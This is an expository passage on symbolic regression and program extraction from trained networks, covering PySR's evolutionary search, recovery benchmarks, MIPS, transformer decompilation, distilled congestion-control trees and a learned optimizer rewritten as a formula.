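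Rescaling the inputs can make a formula longer or shorter. Machine-learning engineers routinely subtract the average from each input and divide by its spread. If they replace a distance $r$ by $r' = (r - 5)/2$, the law $1/r^2$ becomes $1/(2r' + 5)^2$, which needs four more nodes. Division alone would not have lengthened the formula, because the factor of 2 merges into the constant in front.

Taking logarithms helps when the quantities span many orders of magnitude. It turns the power law $y = 3x^2$ into a straight line, $\log y = \log 3 + 2\log x$, and makes equal percentage errors count about equally. With squared error on the original scale, missing an output of 1,000 by 1% adds 100 to the total, while missing an output of 1 by 100% adds only 1, so small outputs have little effect on the search. Cranmer points out that many historical laws are easiest to write in logarithmic units, and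 in his own benchmark of such laws the search has to discover this by itself.

Finally, the user chooses the operators. SymTorch's default set is addition, multiplication, $1/x$, sine and the exponential, with the last two counting as three nodes each. Subtraction isn't in the set, so $x - y$ must be written as $x + (-1) \times y$, which has five nodes instead of three. PySR lets users define their own operators, including ones with sharp corners or jumps, which matter for learned components. The PPO penalty described earlier, for example, uses clipping and ReLU, and a search without them could only approximate its corners with many smooth terms.

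Every extra operator also enlarges the search. Going from four two-input operators to five multiplies the number of formulas with six operators by $(5/4)^6$, or almost four. Users can offset some of this growth with constraints. In PySR, for example, they can forbid a sine inside another sine or limit exponents to three nodes.

### How PySR searches

PySR's method imitates evolution. According to Cranmer's 2023 description, it starts by default with 40 separate populations, each made up of 1,000 random three-node formulas such as $3.2 + x_1$.

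To choose a parent, the program draws 12 formulas at random from one population and ranks them in a tournament. The best wins with probability 0.9. If it loses, the second-best wins with probability 0.9, and so on down the list, so the third-best wins a little under 1% of the time. The program copies the winner and mutates the copy. A mutation may change a constant, exchange one operator for another, insert a node, cut off a branch or replace the whole formula with a new random one.

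About 1% of the time the program picks two parents and swaps branches between them instead, which is called crossover. Suppose the parents are

$$(m_1 \times m_2) + r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{m_1}{r \times r}$$

Swapping the product in the first parent with the $m_1$ in the numerator of the second gives the children $m_1 + r$, which is useless, and $m_1m_2/(r \times r)$, which has the form of Newton's law. Neither parent was close to the law, but each contained part of it.

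Each new formula replaces the oldest one in its population, not the worst, so even a formula that did well early on is eventually removed. Its form survives only if its descendants keep winning tournaments.

PySR doesn't reject every mutation that makes a formula worse. It multiplies two factors to get the chance of acceptance, and the first depends on the increase in loss and on a "temperature" $T$:

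$$\exp\left(-\frac{\text{increase in loss}}{0.1\,T}\right)$$

The temperature falls from 1 to 0 during each round of evolution. For a mutation that raises the loss by 0.02, the first factor is 0.67 when $T = 0.5$ and 0.14 when $T = 0.1$. The program therefore accepts more mutations that raise the loss early in a round, and later it mostly keeps improvements. The second factor favours formulas of sizes that have recently been rare in the population. Tournaments apply a similar correction, so the search keeps working on both short and long formulas instead of concentrating on one size.

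After a round of mutations, PySR simplifies every formula and fits its constants. Without fitting, a formula with the right form can have a large error because its constants are wrong. For example, if the true formula is $9.8t$, the candidate $2t$ would soon lose a tournament. BFGS, a standard optimization method, can change the 2 to 9.8 in a few steps, much faster than random mutations would.

The program has to wait until the end of the round to simplify formulas because some good formulas evolve from useless ones. Cranmer's example is $x \times x - x \times x$, which simplifies to 0. If the program doesn't simplify it, one mutation can turn it into $x \times x - x \times y$.

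In the migration step that follows, each formula in a population has a 5% chance of being replaced by one of the best formulas found so far, and a similar chance of being replaced by a good formula from another population. The populations evolve independently between migrations, so a user can spread them over many processors. The program updates the Pareto front throughout the search and returns it at the end.

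### Choosing one formula

A front may hold a dozen or more formulas, and somebody has to pick one. Tan and colleagues give the score that PySR uses for this. For formula $j$ on the front, it is

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{loss}_j / \text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

where $j-1$ is the next simpler formula. The score measures how much the logarithm of the loss falls for each extra node. Here is an invented front with three formulas:

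| Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | none |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 0.036 | 0.03 |

The second formula has two more nodes than the first and a tenth of its loss, which gives $-\ln(0.1)/2 = 1.15$. The third has four more nodes than the second, but its loss is only 10% lower, which gives $-\ln(0.9)/4 = 0.03$. The rule therefore picks the second formula, which has five nodes.

The score depends only on ratios, so a drop from 0.0004 to 0.00004 counts as much as one from 0.40 to 0.04. This is useful when the data follow an exact law, because the loss collapses at the right formula. It is less useful when a simple formula is already nearly perfect. Tan and colleagues ran into this when they distilled the arithmetic of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was on the front, but the score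 favoured a longer one. For multiplication, it chose

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

Tan and colleagues take the extra terms as a sign of small systematic errors in the model. But the inputs were three-digit whole numbers, and the sine of such numbers varies almost at random, so the sine term is more likely to fit scattered mistakes than to describe anything the model computes.

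Others take the most accurate formula. Xia, Sun and Liu (2025), in *SR-Scientist*, built a language-model agent that submits the equation with the lowest error it has found, because they set out to maximize precision. Accuracy also matters to somebody who wants to replace an optimizer and never look at it again, since small errors can add up over thousands of steps. But the most accurate formula can be harder to understand. In the invented front, it has four more nodes than the one selected by score, and a reader has to work out what they do, although they reduce the loss by only 10% and may describe nothing but the teacher's irregularities. Cranmer argues that the equations scientists adopt are often not the most accurate ones available. Researchers who publish the whole front let readers choose for themselves.

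### Other ways to search

Sparse regression avoids a tree search by choosing from a fixed list of terms. In its best-known version, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), the user writes a library of possible terms, such as $1, x, y, x^2, xy$ and $y^2$. The program fits a coefficient to each term and pushes most of the coefficients to zero, so the result might be $0.5x - 2xy$. This is fast because only the coefficients are unknown. But SINDy can't return a term that isn't in the library, so it could find $1/(x + 0.3)$ only if the user had included that term with the 0.3 already filled in. The library also grows quickly with the number of inputs. For the learned optimizer with 39 inputs, a library of all products of up to five inputs would have more than a million terms.

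*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the terms instead. The program measures how much each term contributes to accuracy on held-out data and drops the ones that contribute little. The enzyme that copies human genes into RNA pauses at some points along the DNA, and the researchers fitted one such equation to data on this pausing. The equation had negative coefficients for methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, which suggested that methylation suppresses pausing. When the researchers used a drug to remove the mark from human cancer cells, pauses became more frequent and stronger.

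Another approach builds the operators into a neural network. In an Equation Learner (EQL) network, as Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe it, the units compute functions such as sine, cosine and logarithm instead of the usual ReLU. Ordinary training with an L1 penalty removes most connections, and the remaining network can be written as a formula. Unlike a genetic search, this approach can use gradients throughout, but the number of layers must be set in advance and limits how deeply functions can be nested. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are similar, except that each unit learns a flexible curve, and a later symbolic search replaces the curves with named functions.

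Neural networks can also guide a search. Deep Symbolic Regression trains a recurrent network to write formulas one symbol at a time and rewards it when they fit. Other programs use a transformer pretrained on a huge number of formulas and data sampled from them, which lets it propose a formula for a new table almost at once. These programs are less reliable outside the range of their training data. When Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave three of them data from $x^2$, their success rates fell sharply for values of $x$ outside that range.

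Language models add scientific knowledge to the search, but researchers disagree about how much of the search the models should do. In LLM-SR, a widely used system, the model writes whole equations as short Python functions, and an ordinary optimizer fits the constants. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) restrict the model to choosing the variables, operators, transformations and maximum depth. PySR then searches within those limits, and fixed numerical rules determine which formulas to keep.

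On 74 textbook physics equations, this division of labour gave more accurate predictions than letting the model write the equations, and it used about 4% as much language-model text as LLM-SR. Xie and colleagues also tried seven harder problems. Models that wrote their own equations did almost perfectly on familiar forms, such as a standard oscillator, and very badly on unusual ones for bacterial growth and for stress in materials. When the model only made the final choice among PySR's formulas, it did poorly even on one of the oscillators, apparently because it couldn't judge small differences in fit.

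They also applied their method to real batteries, with no known formula to recover. It found a relation between a battery's lifetime in charging cycles, $N$, and how far its discharge curve shifts between cycles 10 and 100, $d$:

$$\log_{10} N = 3.208 - 9.535\,d + 4.475\,|0.0411 - d|$$

The formula predicts about 2,470 cycles for a battery with no shift, 650 at $d = 0.0411$ and 330 at $d = 0.1$. On 40 batteries not used in the search, it had an $R^2$ of 0.83. A reader can see at once where the curve has a kink.

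A language model's prior knowledge can help or hinder distillation. If the model is told that the inputs are a gradient and two running averages, it will probably suggest something like a well-known optimizer. That may be right, but the purpose of distilling a learned optimizer is to find out how it differs from known ones.

In *L2G-SR*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address a problem that affects nearly all of these methods. Selecting formulas for low error can favour one with the wrong form. Near zero, for instance, $x - x^3/6$ is almost equal to $\sin x$. They trained a network to estimate how many edits separate a candidate formula from the true one, given only the candidate and a table. In half the rounds, the search uses this estimate instead of the error to choose which formula to revise. In one case, a formula with about 20 times the error of its rival had the better estimate,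 and revising it produced an almost exact formula. On 44 physics problems, 89% of formulas were accurate to within 1% with the estimate, compared with 74% without it. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.33 with the true distances on those problems, so even weak information about structure seems to help.

A last improvement works with several kinds of search. Jiang, Wang and Xue (2026), in *EGG-SR*, note that these three expressions are the same function for positive inputs:

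$$\log(x_1^2x_2^3), \qquad \log(x_1^2) + \log(x_2^3), \qquad 2\log x_1 + 3\log x_2$$

Most programs treat equal expressions as separate candidates and may spend time on each. EGG-SR stores them together in an equality graph. A tree search can then skip branches that repeat earlier work, a network trained by rewards can share one reward among all the equal forms, and a language model's prompt can include the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues report more accurate formulas within the same time limit for all three kinds of search.

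### Why the search gets hard

The number of possible formulas grows with both the size of the tree and the number of inputs. Suppose a formula uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With $n$ operators, the tree has $n + 1$ tips. Each operator position can hold any of the four operations, and each tip can hold any input or a constant. If there are $v$ inputs and $C_n$ possible tree shapes, the number of formulas is

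$$C_n \times 4^n \times (v + 1)^{n+1}$$

The number of shapes is 5 for three operators, 132 for six and 16,796 for ten. This gives the following totals, with the time needed to test them all at a million a second:

| Operators | Two inputs | Eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26,000 (under a second) | 2.1 million (2 seconds) |
| 6 | 1.2 billion (20 minutes) | 2.6 trillion (30 days) |
| 10 | $3.1 \times 10^{15}$ (99 years) | $5.5 \times 10^{20}$ (18 million years) |

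Many of these formulas are duplicates, such as $x + y$ and $y + x$, so there are fewer different functions. But the count treats a constant as a single choice, even though the program still has to find its value. Splitting a network into parts, as in the physics experiments, keeps each search small. Goldie and colleagues had trouble distilling reinforcement-learning rules with many inputs, where no such split was available.

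Virgolin and Pissis (2022) showed in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that no method can solve symbolic regression efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The large number of candidate formulas doesn't prove this by itself, since a clever method might skip most of them.

Their proof turns a known hard problem into a formula search. In the unbounded subset sum problem, one must decide whether a given set of whole numbers can add up to a target if each number can be used any number of times. If the numbers are 6, 9 and 20 and the target is 44, the corresponding formula search allows only addition and uses a table with one row, whose inputs are $x_1 = 6$, $x_2 = 9$ and $x_3 = 20$ and whose output is 44. The formula $x_1 + x_1 + x_1 + x_1 + x_3$ has zero error. If the target is 43, no combination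 works, so no formula has zero error. A program that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve every unbounded subset sum problem quickly.

Real searches allow constants, and the constant 43 fits the second table perfectly. Virgolin and Pissis rule this out by adding a second row in which all inputs and the output are 0. Any formula that fits this row must have a constant of 0, so allowing constants doesn't help.

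*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) criticizes this proof as limited and offers another, based on finding the lowest-weight tree in a network of symbols. Both proofs concern the worst case. The subset sum problem is easy when the target is small, because a program can work upwards from zero and note which totals it can reach. The hard cases therefore involve numbers with many digits, and they look nothing like a force law or an optimizer. The theorem gives a reason not to expect a search program that is both fast and guaranteed to find the best formula, but it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to distil.

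### How often searches find the right formula

Benchmarks test search programs on data from known formulas. The standard one, SRBench, has 130 problems with a known formula, mostly from physics textbooks, and also 122 without one, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) nearly doubled the number of methods SRBench compares. But this latest version mainly ranks programs by how accurately they predict, so the most recent figures for exact recovery come from SRBench's successors.

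Kahlmeyer and colleagues keep 1,000 formulas secret and release only data sampled from them, so nobody can tune a program to the answers. They count a formula as recovered if it equals the true one up to a constant offset or a constant factor. If the true formula is $2x/r$, then $x/r$ and $2x/r + 5$ both count, but $x/r + 5$ doesn't. With default settings, PySR recovered 29% of the formulas, gplearn 5%, and the other three programs almost none. On a separate set of physics formulas, PySR found nearly all of those with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13.

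The recovery rate depends heavily on the scoring. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) accepts a range of equivalent forms for each formula. Under its rules, the search engine inside PySR recovered 44.7% of a set of physics problems, while an earlier study had reported 26.7% for the same engine and problems. Another program, TiSR, reached 69.4%.

Textbook formulas are a poor test of language models, which may remember them. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 239 less familiar problems. Of these, 111 are based on a known equation solved for a different variable, and the other 128 combine standard scientific terms with invented ones. GPT-4o judges whether a formula has the right form after all constants are removed, so a formula with badly wrong constants can still count as correct. Its judgements agreed with those of two of the researchers on 94.6%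 of a sample.

The best system recovered 31.5% of the rearranged equations. The paper gives 28.1% as the best result on the invented ones, but this figure is for the 25 problems from materials science. Averaged over all 128, the best system recovered about 14%. Xia and colleagues later tested several systems on the invented problems and counted only formulas identical to the true one:

| Test | What counts as recovery | PySR | Best system |
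|---|---|---|---|
| Kahlmeyer and colleagues, secret formulas | Equal up to an offset or a factor | 29% | 29% (PySR) |
| *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, physics | Any accepted equivalent form | 44.7% | 69.4% |
| Shojaee and colleagues, rearranged equations | Same form, ignoring constants | not tested | 31.5% |
| Shojaee and colleagues, invented equations | Same form, ignoring constants | not tested | about 14% |
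| Xia and colleagues, invented equations | Identical formula | 4.65% | 7.75% |

Fitting the data is much easier than recovering the formula. With one language model, Xia and colleagues' agent fitted 63.6% of the invented problems to within 1%, not counting the worst 5% of predictions for each problem. It found the true formula for only 7%. PySR fitted 29.5% and found the true formula for 4.65%.

The newest results, from Huang and colleagues in October 2026, continue this pattern. Their system fitted every materials problem and 89% of the physics problems to within 1%. They measured structure by edit distance instead of exact recovery, and on the physics problems the system's formulas differed from the true ones by an average of about a quarter of the true formula's size. This measure is lenient, since it treats $x^2$ and $x^3$ as identical. Huang and colleagues used small language models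 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Shojaee and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o-mini, so these figures are a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do.

The benchmarks also differ from distillation. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports a criticism that SRBench spreads its inputs evenly, which is rare in real physical data. Distillation has the advantage that researchers can choose the teacher's inputs freely. But every benchmark problem has a true formula, while a trained network may not have a short one. If PySR almost never recovers formulas with more than 13 operators even when they exist, a distilled formula of that length is probably just a good fit.

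## Extracting programs from components with memory or branches

The searches described so far need a table in which the same inputs always give the same output, which a component with memory doesn't provide. For example, a network might read bits one at a time and output their parity so far (1 if it has read an odd number of 1s, 0 otherwise). When it reads a 1, the correct output may be 1 or 0, depending on the earlier bits. A table pairing each current bit with the output would therefore contain contradictory rows, and a formula that used only the current bit would be right about half the time.

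Learned optimizers often have this kind of memory. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave each array of parameters in a model, such as the weights of one layer, its own recurrent network. This network receives statistics about the array and the training and validation losses. It exchanges information with the other arrays' recurrent networks and sends signals to a small network that computes each parameter's update. So two parameters with the same gradient and running averages can receive different updates because of what happened earlier in another layer.

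A controller with branches may follow one rule in normal conditions and another in an emergency. A single formula can express this with an "if" operator, but the search then has to find the condition and both rules together, and a formula with only two of the three right may still fit the data badly.

### A window of past inputs

The usual workaround for memory is to give the search a fixed number of past inputs as extra columns. Zheng and colleagues did this for a recurrent optimizer with one input, so a window of 20 steps meant 20 variables. Goldie and colleagues considered the same method for learned policy gradient (LPG), a recurrent network that replaces the rule by which a reinforcement-learning agent updates its behaviour. LPG has 19 inputs, so the same window would need

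$$19 \times 20 = 380 \text{ variables}$$

With 380 inputs, there are about $6 \times 10^{23}$ possible formulas with six operators, by the formula count from the previous section. Testing them at a million a second would take 20 billion years, compared with 30 days for eight inputs. Goldie and colleagues didn't try symbolic distillation on recurrent components.

A window also discards everything that came before it. Nobody can work out the parity of 21 bits from the last 20. A 20-step window also loses part of a running average. If the average keeps 0.9 of its old value at each step, 12% of its weight is on inputs from before the window, and if it keeps 0.999, the share is 98%. OPEN, a learned optimizer that Goldie and colleagues also studied, carries its memory through a whole training run, which can last tens of thousands of steps. Even a second neural network trained on sequences of 20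 or 100 steps imitated it poorly.

The alternative is to keep the memory as a variable and look for two rules:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $y_t$ is the output, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. Researchers can record the hidden state while the network runs, which gives them an ordinary table for $f$ and another for $g$. But the numbers in the hidden state are unlabelled decimals, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

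### From hidden states to a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this step for memories that consist of bits or whole numbers. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), is easiest to follow on parity, for which they found that a network with a single hidden number is enough. Here are invented values for such a network as it reads 10101:

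| Bit read | Hidden number | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.00 | |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 |

The hidden numbers fall into two clusters, one near 0 and one near 0.7. Two clusters can hold one bit, so call it $a$ and let it be 0 in the first cluster and 1 in the second. Each row of the recording then becomes a transition from an old $a$ and an input bit $b$ to a new $a$:

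| Old $a$ | $b$ | New $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new $a$ is 1 exactly when the old $a$ and $b$ differ. This is the "exclusive or" operation, which Python writes as `^`, and the output is always equal to $a$. With $a$ starting at 0, the program repeats two lines for each bit:

```
a = a ^ b
y = a
```

Apart from one temporary variable, this is the program MIPS extracted from its own parity network. The program works for strings of any length, but the network might fail on long ones because small errors in its hidden number could build up.

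On harder tasks, each step takes more work. MIPS first looks for the smallest recurrent network that does the task perfectly. It trains five copies of each size from different random starting weights, increases the size until one copy gets every test example right, and then searches back for the smallest size that works. That size often makes sense for the task. For example, a network needed $k + 1$ hidden numbers to repeat the number from $k$ steps earlier.

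Even the smallest network usually has messy weights. For example, it could store two numbers $p$ and $q$ as $p + q$ and $p - q$, and its outputs would stay the same if the next layer reversed the change. MIPS uses this freedom to choose coordinates in which the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. This simplified the program for adding the last five inputs, which otherwise updated its variables with expressions such as $b - c - d - e + x + 480$. In the simplified program, each variable passes its value to the next, and the program adds up all five.

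MIPS then turns the hidden states into whole numbers or bits. Suppose a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are $1.5k + 0.2$ for $k = 1, 2, 4, 5$, and the program can store $k$ instead. For bits, MIPS tries every labelling of the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters have 24 possible labellings, but sixteen have about 21 trillion, so this works only for a few bits.

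MIPS then fits a rule to each transition table. For bits, it can always list the cases in which the answer is 1, and it looks for a shorter rule based on the number of 1s among the inputs. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula and then a brute-force search through expressions of up to six symbols. It inserts the rules into a standard Python loop.

One of the resulting programs adds two binary numbers. The hidden states of the network it came from form four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit $a$ and a carry bit $b$. If $c$ and $d$ are the next two input bits, the new $a$ is `b ^ c ^ d`, and the new $b$ is 1 if at least two of $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 1. This is the carrying method taught in school. Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved it correct for every pair of ten-bit inputs, which testing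 on samples can't guarantee.

Other programs are correct but strange, and a reader still has to simplify them. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input and outputs 884 minus the result. The one for "and", which should output 1 when both input bits are 1, lists six cases.

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time of the comparison in January 2024, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and 19 went unsolved. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 Turbo had only a short input list and its output list to work from, and current models are much better at programming. The researchers had also removed every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS's score measures only extraction.

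Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the transition table, so the search found no exact rule. Others failed because the network stored information in continuous quantities. This seriously limits extraction from learned optimizers, whose memory often consists of running averages.

### Programs from transformers

Later work moved from recurrent networks to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's attention heads retrieve information directly from earlier positions, so the model doesn't need to update a hidden state step by step.

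In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer so that programs could be extracted from it. Each attention head starts out copying a weighted mixture of values, and training gradually forces it to copy one number from one earlier position. Each arithmetic unit is a tiny network, usually with two inputs. After training, the researchers label each head with a rule, such as "copy the previous value", and use PySR to find a formula for each arithmetic unit.

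The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, while Zhang and colleagues counted 21 for MIPS. But the new method also worked on five tasks with continuous values, including a running average, which its program reproduced with a typical error of 0.0000004. Handling continuous values removes one obstacle to extracting optimizers, but only if researchers build the teacher in this way from the start.

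The design also affects which program comes out. To find the larger of two successive numbers, the network normally learned to compute

$$x_{t-1} + \text{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

When Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic units, the network learned an attention head that copies the larger number. The programs learned with and without those units are both correct, so we can't infer from one network's program how another network does the same task.

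In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate ordinary small transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the full translation would have 16,201,616 lines. They remove the parts that barely affect the network's answers, working in stages so that they never have to write out the full program. The final program has three lines, which count how often each character occurs and choose the character with the highest count.

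A program was accepted if, on at least 90% of inputs, it gave the same answers as the network at every position that counted in training. The networks had trained on strings of fewer than 50 characters, and the test included strings of up to 150. Where a network stayed accurate on long strings, extraction worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed for all six tasks and languages on which the networks didn't stay accurate.

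Huang and colleagues conclude that a network that fails on long strings probably contains no short program to extract. This is plausible, but the method can also miss a program that exists. For strings of nested brackets, it extracted a program when the maximum depth was 2, 4 or 12 but failed when it was 3, because one of its approximations broke down. The depth-3 network probably has a short program too, since the other three do.

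### Policies with branches

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the function that chooses an action from the agent's observations. Two methods from 2018, PIRL and VIPER, were forerunners of today's program extraction. PIRL searched a small programming language for a policy that acted like a trained network, and VIPER trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to do the same. Both also used the network's output in situations that the program or tree had reached, because mistakes by the program or tree can lead to situations that the network never enters.

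Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, extracted policies that decide how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Such a policy has to use the available capacity without sending so fast that the network drops packets. It must infer congestion from delays and losses, and it must run quickly because it may need to change the rate on every round trip.

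The researchers trained a policy network in the same way as Aurora, an earlier learned controller, and recorded its observations and actions. A genetic search then evolved a tree to match them. The tree tests conditions at its branching points and changes the sending rate at its leaves. The search could use arithmetic, comparisons, the slope of a recent series of measurements, and a flag that keeps its value between steps. The tree sets the flag to 1 when serious congestion begins and resets it to 0 when conditions stabilize, so it can store in one bit what would otherwise require a long window of past measurements.

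A single tree didn't suit all conditions, so Sharan and colleagues tested the policy network over a range of bandwidths, delays, queue sizes and loss rates. They divided the conditions into four groups by the network's score, trained a new teacher for each group, and turned each teacher into a tree. In use, a simple classifier picks the tree that fits the current measurements. The four trees have similar structures and differ mostly in their thresholds and in how strongly they react.

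They then compared the controllers on two emulated links. One had a capacity of 30 megabits per second and lost packets at random, and the other switched every five seconds between 20 and 40 megabits per second. The errors below are the average squared gap between the actual and the ideal sending rate. CUBIC is a widely used hand-written rule.

| Controller | Time per decision (microseconds) | Error, random losses | Error, changing capacity |
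|---|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | under 10 | 823.0 | 126.1 |
| Aurora (network) | 864 | 26.3 | 53.2 |
| One tree | 23 | 7.3 | 85.0 |
| Four trees | 37 | 4.1 | 43.8 |

The single tree was about 38 times as fast as the network. It did better than the network on the link with random losses but worse on the link with changing capacity. The four trees did better than the network on both links and were still 23 times as fast. But they came from four specialist teachers, which the comparison doesn't include, so the improvement may come from specialization rather than from the trees. The plotted runs also lasted only 25 seconds.

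A separate experiment gives some evidence that the symbolic form itself helps. When Sharan and colleagues distilled Aurora into a network half its size, the average score fell from 832 to 641. A tree distilled from the smaller network scored 687, better than that network but worse than Aurora.

In more recent work, the teacher can be a language model. *Program Distillation* (2026) uses one to write a control program and revise it based on its performance. *Code to Control* (2026) uses one to write policies from recorded runs, with no teacher network. These methods score a program by the reward it earns, not by how closely it copies a network.

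### Programs written by language models

Language models can also write programs that imitate parts of a trained network. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded how the attention heads of four language models spread attention over the words of simple stories. They gave summaries of these patterns to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote Python functions to predict each pattern from the text alone. Claude then revised its best function for each head after seeing where that function did well and badly. The 1,664 programs, one per head, cost about $150.

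To score a program, the researchers add up the smaller of the real and predicted weights at each position and divide by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two words weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is $0.7/1.3$, or 54%. With the best available program for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. But for 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one Claude had written for a different head, so choosing from a large library mattered more than Claude's analysis of any particular head.

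Hayes and colleagues also put the programs into the models, where each program replaced only a head's attention pattern. They replaced the best-matched heads first and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The average increase in perplexity was as low as 16% with a quarter of the heads replaced. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

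Deleting the same heads instead of replacing them with programs was a more revealing control. In TinyLlama, deletion did no more harm than replacement until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. Many of the heads replaced early attend mainly to the first word and contribute little, so a program can replace one without reproducing anything important. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacement did less harm than deletion at every level tested.

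In a more extreme case, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced two attention heads in GPT-2 with programs. After further training, the model did its test task exactly as required. But it made the same decisions when the researchers removed both programs, so its success was no evidence that the programs contributed.

Working from the weights alone is harder for a language model. Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could name the game that a small network had learned to play, and could repair a failing control network by changing 3.5% of its weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could read weights. He gave it the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no way to run them.

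Claude's local calculations were often right. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it found that the output weights separate the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes. But when Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude found the new groups and then misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it relied on the usual order. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs.

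These were mostly single runs with one model, and Claude had no tools for testing its guesses. Hayes and colleagues' method can discard a bad program because it compares every program with recorded behaviour. A program written from the weights also needs to be checked against recorded behaviour.

Networks with known programs would make it easier to measure how well models read weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an existing method, Neural Decompiling, which trains a model to recover programs from the weights that the Tracr compiler produced from them. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) suggests that language models could write test networks and describe every unit, once the models can make the weights look more like those of trained networks.

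## A learned optimizer rewritten as an update rule

Zheng and colleagues trained a neural network as an optimizer, fitted a formula to it, tested the formula in the network's place, and then retuned the formula for larger tasks. The first network they distilled was the recurrent optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues, which they meta-trained on small handwritten-digit classifiers.

They then ran the teacher and recorded 5,000 samples in a table. Each row contains one parameter's last 20 gradients, rescaled so that every column has the same spread, and the update the teacher made. The search could use arithmetic, powers, exponentials and several functions that flatten or steepen large values. The search took five hours on an ordinary processor, whereas meta-training these small teachers took 3 to 10 minutes.

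### Reading the formula

Here is the example they print:

$$\Delta x_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\text{asinh}(t)}\left[\text{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i})\Big) - 1\right]$$

$\Delta x_t$ is the change to the parameter at step $t$, $g_t$ is the current gradient, and $g_{t-i}$ is the gradient from $i$ steps earlier.

The factor in front is a step size that shrinks over time. For large $t$, $\text{asinh}(t)$ is close to $\ln(2t)$, so the factor falls roughly as $t^{-0.835}$. It is 0.013 at step 0, 0.0011 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100. Zheng and colleagues list only gradients as inputs for this experiment, so they must have given the search the step number as an extra input.

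The sum incorporates past gradients into the update. It applies tanh to each gradient, which barely changes small numbers and keeps large ones between −1 and 1, then multiplies the result by a weight $c_i$. Zheng and colleagues label this part "momentum". In ordinary momentum, the weights shrink by the same factor with every step back, but Zheng and colleagues don't give the 20 values of $c_i$, so a reader can't check whether these weights do too.

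The outer function limits the size of the update. As $z$ rises, $\text{erfc}(z) - 1$ falls from 1 to −1, passing through 0 at $z = 0$. A positive gradient therefore lowers the parameter, as in gradient descent, but no gradient can move it further than the current step size. If we ignore the sum, a gradient of 0.5 at step 10 changes the parameter by −0.00057, and a gradient of 5 changes it by −0.0011, less than twice as much. Sinh does the opposite of clipping, although Zheng and colleagues count it among the functions that act like clipping. It turns 5 into 74, and here this only makes the outer function reach its limit sooner.

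These features are plausible. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and Metz (2020) had already found momentum, clipping and step-size schedules in learned optimizers by analysing the networks directly instead of fitting a formula.

### Testing the search on known optimizers

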